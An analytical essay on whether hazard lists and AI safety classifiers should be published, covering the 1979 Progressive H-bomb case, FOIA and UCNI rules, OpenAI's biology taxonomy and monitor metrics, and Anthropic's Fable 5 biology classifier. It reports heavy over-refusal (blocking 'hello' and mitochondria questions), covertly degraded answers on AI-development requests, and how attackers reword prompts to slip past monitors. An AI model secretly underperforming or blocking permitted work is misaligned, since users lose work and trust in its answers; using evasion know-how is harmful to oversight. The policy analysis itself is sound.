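A federal court in Wisconsin had to make that judgement in 1979. The Progressive, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". The magazine said that everything in the article was available to a diligent reader. The US government asked the court to stop publication, arguing that the government could censor even public information if drawing it together threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm.

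Judge Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) explained that he had found concepts in Morland's article that he could not find in the public literature. Even where the facts were public, he gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to pick out the relevant ones. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive approaches.

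Warren then compared the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly stopping the article would infringe press freedom, which a later court could put right, while wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war. This reasoning leaves out probability, so even a small chance of catastrophe will outweigh almost anything else unless someone also estimates how much publication changes that chance. Warren had little basis for such an estimate. He observed that wise and patriotic experts disagreed about the case, and he decided against appointing a panel of independent experts because it would only add more opinions.

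He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details of the bomb to debate nuclear policy. That is a fair point about a weapon design, but it carries less weight for an indicator list, because people need some idea of which questions a company blocks to argue about whether it blocks the right ones.

In June 1979 the magazine presented new evidence that two government reports had been on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, for years after officials declassified them by mistake. Both sides agreed that one report revealed the ideas the government called the essential secret. Warren kept the injunction anyway in his ruling that month in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* He held that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain, and cited an appeals court that had distinguished guesses in the press from official disclosure, because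 readers discount guesses and trust people in a position to know. He also set aside several newspaper and magazine articles because they mentioned many ideas that might or might not matter, which he considered markedly different from specifying the ones that do.

That distinction is useful for anyone designing a public version of a hazard list. Readers learn much less from a long, unranked list of topics than from a short list of the decisive ones. But they learn more from a list if it is official. If NNSA publishes a list of twenty ideas, readers can assume that most of them matter, whereas they cannot know whether any of the ideas on a magazine's list do.

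Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote a letter to Senator John Glenn identifying public sources that revealed the alleged secret. The letter was the closest thing to an indicator list in the affair. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, the Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers then printed it. The Department thus treated the identification of public sources as secret.

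The government gave up trying to block the article after newspapers published the secret, and The Progressive ran it in November 1979, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. No higher court ruled on whether the government may suppress a compilation of public facts. The case therefore shows only that one judge accepted the theory for a detailed account of the most destructive weapon in existence, which makes it a poor guide to how a court would treat a list of topics.

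The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, had urged the parties to settle out of court. It warned in its brief that other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, could raise the same conflict.

### A public list of what may be said

The Department of Energy also published lists of the nuclear information it had declassified. *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946 to the Present* (2001) records in order the declassification decisions of the Department and its predecessors, often in the original wording. Its notice describes it as a historical record of the amount and types of information declassified, and officials still had to use classification guides for actual decisions.

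Such a list carries some of the same risk as a guide, because a reader who knows everything officials may say about a subject can start to infer what they may not say. The Department nevertheless published seven editions. It marked the eighth, 169 pages long and dated 2002, "Official Use Only" and did not publish it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002* reports that the group then obtained it through a freedom-of-information request.

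The Department marked sensitive unclassified documents "Official Use Only" before CUI replaced that marking, so there is at least one precedent for a member of the public obtaining a restricted government list of nuclear topics by asking for it. It is a limited precedent for releasing an indicator list, because everything on the released list was already declassified, while an indicator list covers topics that officials still worry about.

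The record became harder to follow after 2002. An archive kept by the Federation of American Scientists lists shorter reports on Restricted Data up to the period 2008–2010. In *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions*, a published exchange of letters with the Department, Pfeiffer (2019) asked for a successor to the 2002 list. A contractor handling the request told him about the Department's public classification bulletins, and the Department eventually sent him documents. When the Department revised its Restricted Data rules in 2018, it dropped an annual report for lack of public interest, having received one request for it since 1997. However, there may have been few requests because few people knew the report existed.

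### Requesting the indicator list

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. It applies to Anthropic's written rules or its classifier only if an agency has copies. NNSA presumably kept a copy of its own list, so the Act would apply to that.

A CUI marking would not decide the request. The regulation on *CUI Program Management* requires the agency to look at the content of the information and at the exemptions in the Act, whether or not anybody has marked the document. The Act has nine exemptions, and several could apply:

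- Exemption 1 covers properly classified national security information, and would matter only if the list contained some.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. Restricted Data falls under it, and section 148 refers to it expressly for UCNI.
- Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, which might include anything Anthropic contributed.
- Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, and fits badly, since NNSA gave the finished list to an outside company.
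- Exemption 7 covers some law-enforcement records, but NNSA would have to show that it compiled the list for law enforcement.

No exemption covers unclassified information merely because an agency considers it dangerous. A regulation or a government-wide policy is enough to make information CUI, but Exemption 3 requires a statute. NNSA could therefore have correctly marked its list as CUI and still have no ground for withholding it. If the list is UCNI, however, the agency has a statute written for that purpose and would probably succeed in withholding the detailed entries.

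The agency would have more trouble withholding the whole list. The Act requires an agency to release any part that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The obvious candidates for release are the benign subjects that the list is meant to let through, the number of entries and perhaps the broadest headings. A requester who got only blacked-out pages could sue. Under section 148, courts review UCNI decisions by the same procedure as other information requests, so a judge would review the decision afresh, could read the list in private, and would expect the agency to justify withholding it. However, judges tend to defer to agencies on nuclear secrets.

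Even a refusal could show a requester which regime applies, because an agency has to name the exemption it relies on. A refusal under section 148 would reveal that NNSA treats the list as UCNI.

If NNSA released the list, the requester could probably publish it. The CUI rules bind outsiders through agreements, and agencies don't need an agreement with someone who receives a document under the Act. NNSA might still have to control its own copy, because disclosure under the Act does not automatically count as public release.

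A 1983 amendment to Section 148 required quarterly reports for interested persons on how the Department used its power to withhold information. Congress repealed that requirement in 2013, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. The Department's regulation still contains a similar one, both in the 2022 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations and in the current text. By the end of each quarter, the Office of Classification must identify any information it has newly determined to be UCNI and explain how that information meets the criteria and why only the minimum necessary is being withheld. Anyone can request a copy of the report in writing.

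On paper, this reporting duty is almost exactly what critics of secret hazard lists ask for, a regular public justification that does not disclose the information itself. The regulation does not show whether the office still writes the reports, and the office could easily neglect a duty that Congress has already dropped from the statute. If it does write them, the reports for 2024 and 2025 should mention the indicator list, provided that the list contained information newly determined to be UCNI. They would not mention a list assembled from topics that older guidance already covered.

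### Whether the classifier is controlled too

If the list is controlled, what Anthropic made from it may be too, including the synthetic prompts, the trained classifier and the labels it gives to users' conversations. The definitions in the UCNI regulation (2008) and the CUI regulation (2016) were not written with trained models in mind.

The CUI rules apply when someone re-uses information, which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as incorporating, restating or paraphrasing it in a new document. A synthetic prompt written to illustrate an indicator comes close to paraphrasing it. This would give Anthropic a legal reason, in addition to its worry about evasion, to withhold the harmful prompts, but it would hardly apply to a benign question about radiotherapy.

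It is harder to determine whether the rules cover the classifier. The broad definitions support control. UCNI can be any fact or concept from the government "regardless of its physical form", and the rules apply to products that contain or reveal it as well as to documents. However, a trained classifier consists of numbers that nobody can read as a list. The CUI definition of a document also covers only material over which an agency has authority, and Anthropic built the classifier for its own use. CUI excludes information that a company holds in its own systems if it neither came from an agency nor was created for one. The drafters had no reason to consider whether a set of trained numbers "came from" the list that shaped it.

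A sensible test would be how much of the list a person could recover from the classifier's labels. One label reveals very little, especially from a classifier that has flagged conversations about the news, but thousands together might show roughly where the list's boundaries lie, which is the compilation problem. Someone with a private copy of the classifier could collect as many labels as they liked, so the case for controlling copies is much stronger than for controlling single answers. An outside auditor who asked Anthropic for a copy might then need the government's permission as well as the company's.

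If each label were UCNI, no company could operate the classifier. Anthropic would pass controlled information to an unauthorised person whenever a user could tell that the classifier had flagged a message, and the rules penalise negligent transfers as well as deliberate ones. NNSA has presumably concluded that ordinary use reveals nothing it needs to protect, or has addressed the issue in its agreement with Anthropic.

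The UCNI rules in the Code of Federal Regulations already require anyone who holds material that they think may contain or reveal UCNI to consult a reviewing official, who decides whether it does. If such an official has ruled on the classifier, NNSA could publish the ruling without disclosing any indicator. Other developers would then know how the rules apply before they trained a classifier on a government list.

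## OpenAI's published categories of biological threat content

OpenAI wrote its own rules for biology, so it decides how much of them to publish. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) summarizes them. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to report its tests and safeguards. ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks, was the first product that OpenAI treated as having "High" biological capability, meaning that it might give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence of this, but as a precaution it activated the safeguards that its safety framework requires at that level.

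### Two pathways and an unprinted list of tactics

The threat model has two pathways. In the first, which is the official threshold for High capability, an AI model helps novices acquire or create known biological threats and deploy them. In the second, which came from the experts who took part in the threat modelling, it helps experts create, modify and deploy known threats.

OpenAI and outside experts then worked out, phase by phase, how different kinds of attacker might obtain or modify a known respiratory virus. They compiled a repository of dozens of tactics, none of which appear in the system card. The card does include OpenAI's test for which steps matter most. A step is critical if an attacker cannot do without it, several types of attacker share it, and AI would be central to completing it. In the banknote example, finding the right paper would be critical if amateurs and gangs both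 need it and a chatbot helps a lot with the search.

Readers can challenge this test without knowing any of the steps. For example, a step that only one type of attacker needs doesn't count as critical, however much the model helps with it. It doesn't count as semi-critical either, because OpenAI's definition of that term also requires the step to be common. The internal version may deal with such cases, but nothing in the public version indicates that it does.

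OpenAI also states its main assumption, that an attacker would have to question the model persistently over weeks or months. It lists developments that would make it revisit the threat model, such as more hostile relations between states and changes in the regulation of contract laboratories. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), posted a month earlier, the company conceded that its capability assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about weapons development.

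### The three categories

OpenAI derived a taxonomy of biological content from the threat model. It published the parts it calls most important, which suggests that the taxonomy has others.

| Category | What it covers | What general users get | What vetted users may get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help associated with real bioweapons work and unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as evading the checks on DNA orders | A refusal | A refusal |
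| High-risk dual-use biology | Help that makes a meaningful difference to designing, modifying, growing, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, even for vaccines or medicines | At most a high-level answer | Detailed answers |
| Low-risk dual-use biology | General explanations and overviews that would not directly enable laboratory work | An answer | An answer |

The last column describes a trusted access programme that OpenAI was still building in July 2025 (Anthropic runs programmes of the same kind).

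The two dual-use categories differ largely in level of detail. Under a similar scheme for banknotes, anyone could ask why notes have watermarks, but a question about how to make watermarked paper would get only a general answer, even though stationers make such paper every day. A list of topics would therefore not show how the categories are divided, because "watermarks" would appear in both.

Much ordinary biology has no obvious category under the published definitions. A student who asks why her yeast won't grow wants practical laboratory advice, which is more than the low-risk category allows. Yeast reproduces itself, so on a literal reading her question belongs in the high-risk category. Biosecurity specialists normally use "biological agent" for dangerous organisms, and OpenAI may well intend this, but the definition does not say so. The phrase "meaningfully uplifting" probably exempts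 her question, but OpenAI does not define it. OpenAI's internal policy, which the student can't read, presumably settles such cases.

Toxins do not reproduce, so the published definition of the high-risk category excludes them, yet OpenAI used a toxin in one of its tests of the same safeguards. The rule in use is probably broader than the published one. Readers can find this discrepancy by comparing two parts of the document, which is an argument for publishing even coarse definitions.

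OpenAI admits that its policy sometimes conflicts with expert opinion, because experts don't fully agree on dual-use technologies. It considers excessive refusal the more likely error. Sixteen testers with relevant PhDs, whose main task was to break the safeguards, also reported 25 cases where the model seemed needlessly cautious about safe biology.

### The two-stage monitor

OpenAI used the taxonomy to train the model and to run a separate two-stage monitor. A fast classifier first checks only whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in steps before answering) determines which category, if any, the response falls into and whether the user may see it. The monitor covers all ChatGPT agent traffic and checks the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and its final answers.

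| Stage | What it has to recognise | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier | Biology, as opposed to other subjects | Content resembling real traffic, with synthetic labels | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning model | Weaponization or high-risk dual-use content among other biology | Deliberately hard cases, labelled by biology experts | 0.838 | 0.647 |

The first stage's 96% recall largely reflects OpenAI's choice of a threshold meant to catch at least 95% of biology-related content. The classifier's precision means that about a quarter of the content it passes on is unrelated to biology. This uses extra computing time but should rarely affect users, because the second stage can clear that content.

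It is tempting to multiply the two recalls, get 0.80, and conclude that the monitor catches 80% of dangerous content. For a harmful item that passes through both stages once, the correct calculation is

share caught = (share of harmful items that stage one passes on) × (share of those that stage two flags).

OpenAI published neither of these factors. The 0.960 is the share of all biology content that the first stage passes on, and only a tiny part of that content is harmful. Suppose a classifier for banknote conversations is run on 1,000, ten of them from forgers, and misses 40. The recall would be 0.960 whether those 40 included all ten from forgers or none. Forgers who disguise their subject are more likely than film students to be missed.

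The second figure comes from yet another population, the hard cases, which included attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and borderline cases between the two dual-use categories. A typical harmful request is probably easier to recognise. The monitor also checks each turn of a conversation at several points, so it may have more than one chance to catch a harmful request, and the model refuses many requests before the monitor has anything to block. The true share could be well above 80% or below it.

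The second precision figure is just as hard to use. It means that about a third of the reasoning model's flags in the test were wrong, but a reader who wants to know how often the monitor blocks harmless questions needs the false-positive rate. Let h be the number of harmful examples in the test and n the number of benign ones. The reasoning model correctly flagged 0.838h examples. These made up 64.7% of its flags, so it also flagged about 0.457h benign examples, and

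false-positive rate = 0.457 × h / n.

OpenAI does not say what share of the test examples were harmful. The false-positive rate on the benign examples was 46% if half were harmful and 15% if a quarter were. The rate on everyday biology questions is almost certainly much lower, because OpenAI chose the test examples for their difficulty, but it can't be calculated from the published figures. OpenAI says that it accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous content and that the monitor will sometimes block safe uses. Publishing the number of benign examples in the test and the false-positive rate on ordinary biology questions would have shown how often that happens.

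### The public summary and the internal report

OpenAI calls the safeguards section a "public summary" of an internal Safeguards Report, which contains further details "not suitable for public disclosure (such as information potentially useful to attackers)". Usefulness to attackers is only an example, so OpenAI may have withheld details for other reasons. The summary doesn't list what is missing, and readers can't tell how much longer the internal report is. The internal report went to the Safety Advisory Group, which found the safeguards sufficient. According to the company's June post, that group consists of OpenAI's own leaders.

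OpenAI has published both its threat model and a related experiment, so readers can check some of its reasoning. The taxonomy is meant to stop people from collecting harmless-looking pieces of information that add up to something dangerous, a risk OpenAI rates as low based on that one experiment. Contractors with scientific training outside biology took 60-minute quizzes on two dangerous biological agents, with and without ChatGPT agent. With it, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one quiz and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a modest one. More importantly, the threat model concerns attackers who persist for weeks or months, and an hour-long quiz is weak evidence of what they could do.

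An outside reader can't judge whether OpenAI picked the right critical steps or whether the dozens of tactics leave out an important one. A biologist who records refusals of harmless questions usually can't tell which safeguard or category was responsible, which is the same problem the testers of Claude Fable 5 faced.

Some omissions seem to have little to do with security. In the exercise with the sixteen PhDs, 16 of 179 submissions scored above OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. For each, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content, but it doesn't say how many submissions fell into each group. Those counts would show how often the scoring guide, which OpenAI derived from its threat model, gave a dangerous rating to content that the policy permits.

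OpenAI has shown a few outsiders more than it has published. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, received the policy text and the monitor's written reasoning. Over four rounds of testing, it found seven universal attacks, which are techniques that work on many different harmful requests, and OpenAI patched them. For GPT-5, the institute again received unpublished material, including the biological content policy and the design of the monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that one of the institute's attacks got past every layer of safeguards.

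These results support both secrecy and disclosure. OpenAI acknowledges that inside information made weaknesses easier to find, so publishing it would presumably help attackers too. But OpenAI learned of the weaknesses only because it had shown outsiders what it hides from the public. How much the policy text helped is unclear, because the testers could also read the monitor's reasoning, which seems more useful for adjusting an attack. The institute was testing whether people could get round the rules, not whether the rules block the right things. OpenAI reports no outside assessment of the latter beyond that of the experts who reviewed the threat model.

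NTI published *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, in which its consultant Teran praises the precautionary classification and the transparency of the system card. She presents the three categories as traffic-light levels, though the card uses no colours. She writes that OpenAI looks for patterns of prolonged misuse instead of trying to block every dangerous question, but the monitor also checks all traffic and blocks individual responses. Her open questions concern resistance to attacks, the vetting of researchers and the speed of detection. She does not ask whether the categories are drawn correctly, and the summary would have given her little basis for judging this.

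FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours attacking ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI, FAR.AI found the product more resistant than comparable models but warned that its heavy reliance on monitoring could be a single point of failure. If so, the quality of the taxonomy that the monitor applies matters even more.

### From ChatGPT agent to GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it repeated the three definitions word for word, along with the monitor's figures. It explained that it had run no new tests because the monitor was the same. That is reasonable for the second stage, which was tested on a fixed set of hard cases, but less convincing for the first. The first stage's precision depends on how much of the traffic concerns biology, and GPT-5 may have attracted a different mix of questions.

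The taxonomy later applied to more conversations. In testing for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI matched some outside experts' scoring guides to its biological taxonomy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reported that the model was the first of its quick-answering "Instant" models to be treated as High in biology. OpenAI later gave all three GPT-5.6 models the same rating.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) keeps the phrase "public summary" and the sentence about attackers almost unchanged, but other parts of the disclosure changed considerably.

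| | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathways | Novices and experts, both with known threats | Same | Novices with known pathogens; experts with novel ones |
| Attack scenarios | One lifecycle, with dozens of unprinted tactics | Reference to the July card | Three unpublished scenarios, and four more in development |
| Categories | Three, with definitions | Same three, same wording | A taxonomy, without definitions of its categories |
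| Monitor performance | Each stage separately | July figures repeated | Both stages together |

The Astra card reports the two stages together, which is an improvement because the 2025 figures could not be combined, although the test again used deliberately difficult examples. The card also drops the definitions, which makes it less informative. A biologist who reads only this card learns that a taxonomy exists and that the monitor blocks whatever it rates as high risk. The card does give some examples of restricted help, such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus or improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin. The mention of toxins supports the suspicion that the 2025 definition was narrower than the actual rule. Two or three such examples may be more useful to a blocked scientist than an abstract definition, but OpenAI could easily have printed both.

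OpenAI also reports that Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of the benign biology prompts in a test set, up from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe prompts, up from 94.3% for Sol. An outside test by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found a similar trade-off. The public can now debate whether the trade-off was worthwhile, which the July 2025 figures did not allow. But the 2.2% covers only the model's own refusals, without the monitor, and OpenAI decided which prompts counted as benign.

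Two technical changes make the rules harder to examine from outside. Astra's first stage now includes activation classifiers, which check the model's internal calculations for patterns that suggest it is about to produce harmful content. These classifiers learn from examples, so there is no written rule that OpenAI could publish for them. Astra can also apply a stricter boundary in high-risk situations, including for users OpenAI has flagged, and refuse a wider range of dual-use questions. Two biologists may therefore get different answers to the same question. A researcher who sends hundreds of borderline questions to map the usual boundary might trigger the stricter one and measure that instead.

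### A public engine for private policies

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download and run. An ordinary classifier learns its rules during training, so changing a rule usually means retraining it. The operator of gpt-oss-safeguard instead supplies a written policy and the content to be judged, and the model reasons about how the policy applies and returns a label. A company worried about counterfeit banknotes could write a page of rules, submit the prop maker's question about paper, then add an exception for film props and resubmit the question without retraining the model.

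OpenAI calls its internal version of gpt-oss-safeguard Safety Reasoner, and describes the second stage of Astra's monitor as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. The public can therefore inspect a model similar to the one that applies the biology taxonomy, but the taxonomy's full text remains private.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the models on a test that supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger public model scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6% and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. These scores understate how accurately the models judge individual policies. For example, if the test used ten policies and the errors were independent, a model that judged each policy correctly 92.6% of the time would score about 46%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies,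 so readers can't convert the scores into an error rate for a single policy.

The approach has limits that matter for a field like biology. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests a dedicated classifier may be better for complex risks. Reasoning about every message is also slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what its own Safety Reasoner should examine. The reasoning that gpt-oss-safeguard writes out could help a user understand why a filter blocked her, but OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material that doesn't reflect the policy.

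The open engine is useful for outside scrutiny mainly to people who have a policy to put into it. A biologist could enter the three definitions from July 2025 and try them on a hundred routine laboratory questions to see where the wording is ambiguous. This would test the published definitions, but would reveal only indirectly how the longer policy that OpenAI applies works. An auditor who received that policy in confidence could test it on their own computers, without access to OpenAI's systems. Anyone with a leaked copy could do the same, and would have a rough imitation of the monitor to practise against. Releasing the engine has therefore given OpenAI a stronger reason to keep the full policy secret.

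## Anthropic's biology classifier for Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its biology classifier blocked almost every question about biology. Users saw a notice, and a weaker Claude model took over as a fallback. Anthropic had warned that most biology requests would go to the fallback but had not published the classifier's rules, so users learned the limits by trial and error. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the rules. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the rewrite worked and reports that it cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, but the rules remain unpublished.

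### Mitochondria, proteins and "hello"

One user posted a screenshot of Fable 5 declining the request "Tell me about mitochondria", according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the fallback the day after launch. By the time that article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier in the meantime, or the classifier may label the same question inconsistently. Without the rule text or a record of changes, users can't tell which explanation is right.

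Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, told the Journal that Fable 5 refused everything he typed, including "hello", and he suspected that his earlier chats about biology were the cause. He was guessing, but a classifier that reads more than the latest message could behave that way. If he was right, a published list of blocked topics would not have explained why "hello" was refused.

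Anthropic's first reason is a change in its threat model. In 2025 its classifiers blocked a narrow range of material and were meant to stop people with basic technical training. With Fable 5 it worries about sophisticated actors, including states, who know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Anthropic says its tests showed that the model could give such people capabilities they could not find anywhere else, and it cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably run offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. It also shows how hard it is to tell dangerous work from harmless research with the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

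The classifier blocked even questions about mitochondria, which would be of no use to a state weapons programme, because Anthropic could not yet reliably separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology. It chose to block nearly all biology rather than delay the model for weeks or months. People who wanted Fable 5 for programming got it sooner as a result, but those who wanted it for biology mostly couldn't use it. That trade was defensible for the simplest questions, because the weaker model can explain mitochondria well. Researchers who needed the stronger model lost more, and The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

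In *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post published by Cremieux, an anonymous biologist argued that Anthropic made strong public claims about biological risk while showing little public evidence of competence in biology, and that such claims made regulation that could hold back new treatments more likely. The timing gave the argument some force, because the US government had just ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 for foreign nationals, and Anthropic had taken the model offline in response. It later restored the model. The biologist feared a rule that would make every developer copy Fable 5's launch safeguards, including its blocks on undergraduate coursework and questions about personal health.

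The blocked coursework is good evidence that the classifier was crude, which Anthropic did not dispute. Whether the model is dangerous has to be judged from the capability tests, not the blocked coursework, because a company can guard clumsily against a real danger.

### How Anthropic rewrote the rules

Anthropic began with the classifier's constitution, spending several weeks describing benign uses in detail so that the classifier would learn to allow them. In a constitution about banknotes, for example, a crude first version might block anything about how notes are made. The rewrite would add that teachers may ask about the history of paper money, collectors about how to date an old note and shopkeepers about how to check a new one.

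Blocked users most want to read exceptions like these, but a forger would also learn from them whom to impersonate. Anthropic published only the general subjects of the exceptions, such as interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and learning biology in a course.

Experts inside and outside the company then commented on the changes. Anthropic describes these experts as diverse but doesn't name them, list their fields or report any objection they raised. A list of fields alone would let readers see whether the experts included teachers and doctors or only weapons specialists.

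The team then wrote new training data based on the revised constitution and retrained the classifier. Finally, Anthropic checked that the new version would still "generally" trigger on harmful content and on dual-use research, but the announcement gives no detection rate.

Even after the rewrite, the classifier blocks some questions that Anthropic considers very likely benign. The company calls this band a safety margin, and its diagram places it between the clearly benign questions and the dual-use ones. A developer might want such a margin to catch dual-use questions that users have reworded to seem harmless. Suppose a banknote classifier gives most dual-use questions a score above 0.5 and most benign ones a score below 0.4. If a forger rewords a dual-use question until its score drops from 0.5 to 0.35, a threshold of 0.45 would let it through. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch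 it, but would also block every harmless question that scores between 0.3 and 0.4. At launch, Anthropic made the margin wide enough to cover most of biology. The August version has a narrower margin, but the diagram has no scale to show how narrow it is.

Some false positives are therefore intended. A student whose question falls in the margin goes to the same fallback as a virologist whose question counts as dual-use, although Anthropic has no real worry about the student. Separate notices for the two cases would reassure the student, but they would also show an attacker how close his latest wording came to passing, which is a fair reason to keep the notice vague. Anthropic could more easily publish a sample of the questions that the launch classifier blocked and the new one allows. The sample would give away little, because Fable 5 now answers those questions for anybody, and it would show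 readers what kind of mistake the rewrite corrected.

### What the 85% figure measures

The 85% figure is the reduction in fallbacks in Anthropic's own testing. It doesn't show whether the classifier improved, because switching the classifier off would have eliminated fallbacks entirely. A developer can reduce false alarms by training a classifier to make finer distinctions, which Anthropic says it did, or by raising the threshold for flagging a request, which also lets more harmful requests through. Readers could distinguish between the two by comparing the detection rates before and after the change, but Anthropic has published neither.

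Suppose the banknote classifier sent 10,000 questions to the fallback at launch, 20 of them from forgers, and sends 1,500 after an update. If it still catches all 20 forgers, precision rises from 0.2% to 1.3%. If it now catches only ten, precision still rises, to about 0.7%, and honest users are just as pleased. For any 85% cut,

new precision / old precision = (share of correct flags kept) / 0.15.

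So precision more than triples even if the classifier has lost half of what it used to catch.

The share of biology questions that still fall back after the update also depends on how many the classifier blocked at launch. If it blocked 95%, which is one reading of "almost all", and users kept asking the same mix of questions, about 14% would still fall back. Many of those would be dual-use questions that Anthropic means to block.

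*Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September launch announcement for the next version, says the safeguards fire 85% less often on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine. In August Anthropic had used the same percentage for all biology fallbacks. Research questions still fall back, so if they had made up a tenth of the fallbacks at launch, an 85% drop among elementary questions would have cut the total by only about 77%. The two descriptions agree only if nearly all the fallbacks at launch came from elementary questions. That is possible, because few professional biologists would keep using a model that avoids biology, but one of the descriptions may be imprecise.

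A change of rules can also look like a gain in accuracy. The September announcement reports about 60% fewer interventions by the cybersecurity safeguards and attributes part of the drop to a decision to let Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities. Flagging such a search was correct under the old rules but would be a false alarm under the new ones. Some of the improvement in biology presumably also comes from changed rules, and a reader could separate that from a gain in accuracy only by comparing the old rules with the new.

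The figure excludes professional research. Fable 5 still deliberately passes requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so under Anthropic's rules a virologist's rerouted request is not a false positive.

Outsiders can measure over-blocking because the fallback notice is visible. If the fallback rate were around 3%, a biology teacher could estimate it to within one percentage point by submitting about 1,100 textbook questions. Measuring how often the classifier misses harmful requests would take hundreds of such requests, which no responsible outsider would write without permission. Anthropic's announcement cites no outside test of either rate. The company probably knows its live false-positive rate, since it wrote in 2025 that its monitoring allows it to identify that rate.

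Anthropic also publishes an indirect measure of how much the safeguards reduce Fable's performance. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a gap between their scores comes from tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. On a set of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. The gap is tiny, but it would be tiny however strict the biology classifier was if the tasks included little virology. The same page also reports that Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6% on a protein-design test, above the 79.1% of Mythos 5.1. The fallback model therefore needs attention too, because switching to it is protective only if it is clearly weaker or has adequate limits of its own.

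### What a blocked user gets to know

For requests about developing frontier AI systems, Anthropic had Fable 5 give deliberately worse answers without notifying the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) and Understanding AI reported that Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph on page 13 of a 319-page system card. Researchers found the paragraph within hours. By late evening on the day after launch, Anthropic had replaced the hidden weakening with a visible fallback to Claude Opus 4.8, and a spokesperson apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

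Anthropic had defended the restriction as a way to avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms of use. That is a reason to restrict answers, but it doesn't explain the secrecy. The most likely argument for secrecy is that an attacker who sees a notice can reword his request until the notice stops appearing. Anthropic accepted that risk in biology from the start.

The company estimated that the hidden measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but the share would be higher for people who build AI models. If they send 1% of all requests and receive all the weakened answers, 3% of their answers are affected. They can't tell which ones, so they have reason to doubt all of them. A researcher who runs a thousand test questions to measure the model might have thirty spoiled results and no way of finding them. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton, told the Journal he had rarely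 seen a safeguard meet such uniform disdain.

Some critics also suspected Anthropic's motives. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that the company would use its best model for frontier AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Limits on AI development hamper Anthropic's competitors, so the suspicion is natural. The biology classifier gives the company no such advantage and annoys paying customers, but users who learn that one safeguard worked in secret have less reason to trust what Anthropic says about the others.

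Anthropic told users considerably more about its cybersecurity safeguards. As of July 2026, its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* listed two blocked categories with examples. "Prohibited use" covers activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, and Anthropic grants no exemptions for it through its application programme. "High risk dual use" covers work such as exploiting vulnerabilities, for which defenders can apply for an exemption. According to the trade publication SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic used four categories for Fable 5, adding low-risk dual use and benign use. The scheme resembles OpenAI's three categories for biology.

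| Subject | What a blocked user sees | What Anthropic has published about the boundary | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, on Fable 5 | A notice and a weaker model's answer | Broad subjects that stay blocked or are now allowed | Send feedback, or seek verification as a scientist |
| Frontier AI development, on Fable 5 at launch | Nothing | One paragraph in the system card | Nothing, without knowing about the weakening |
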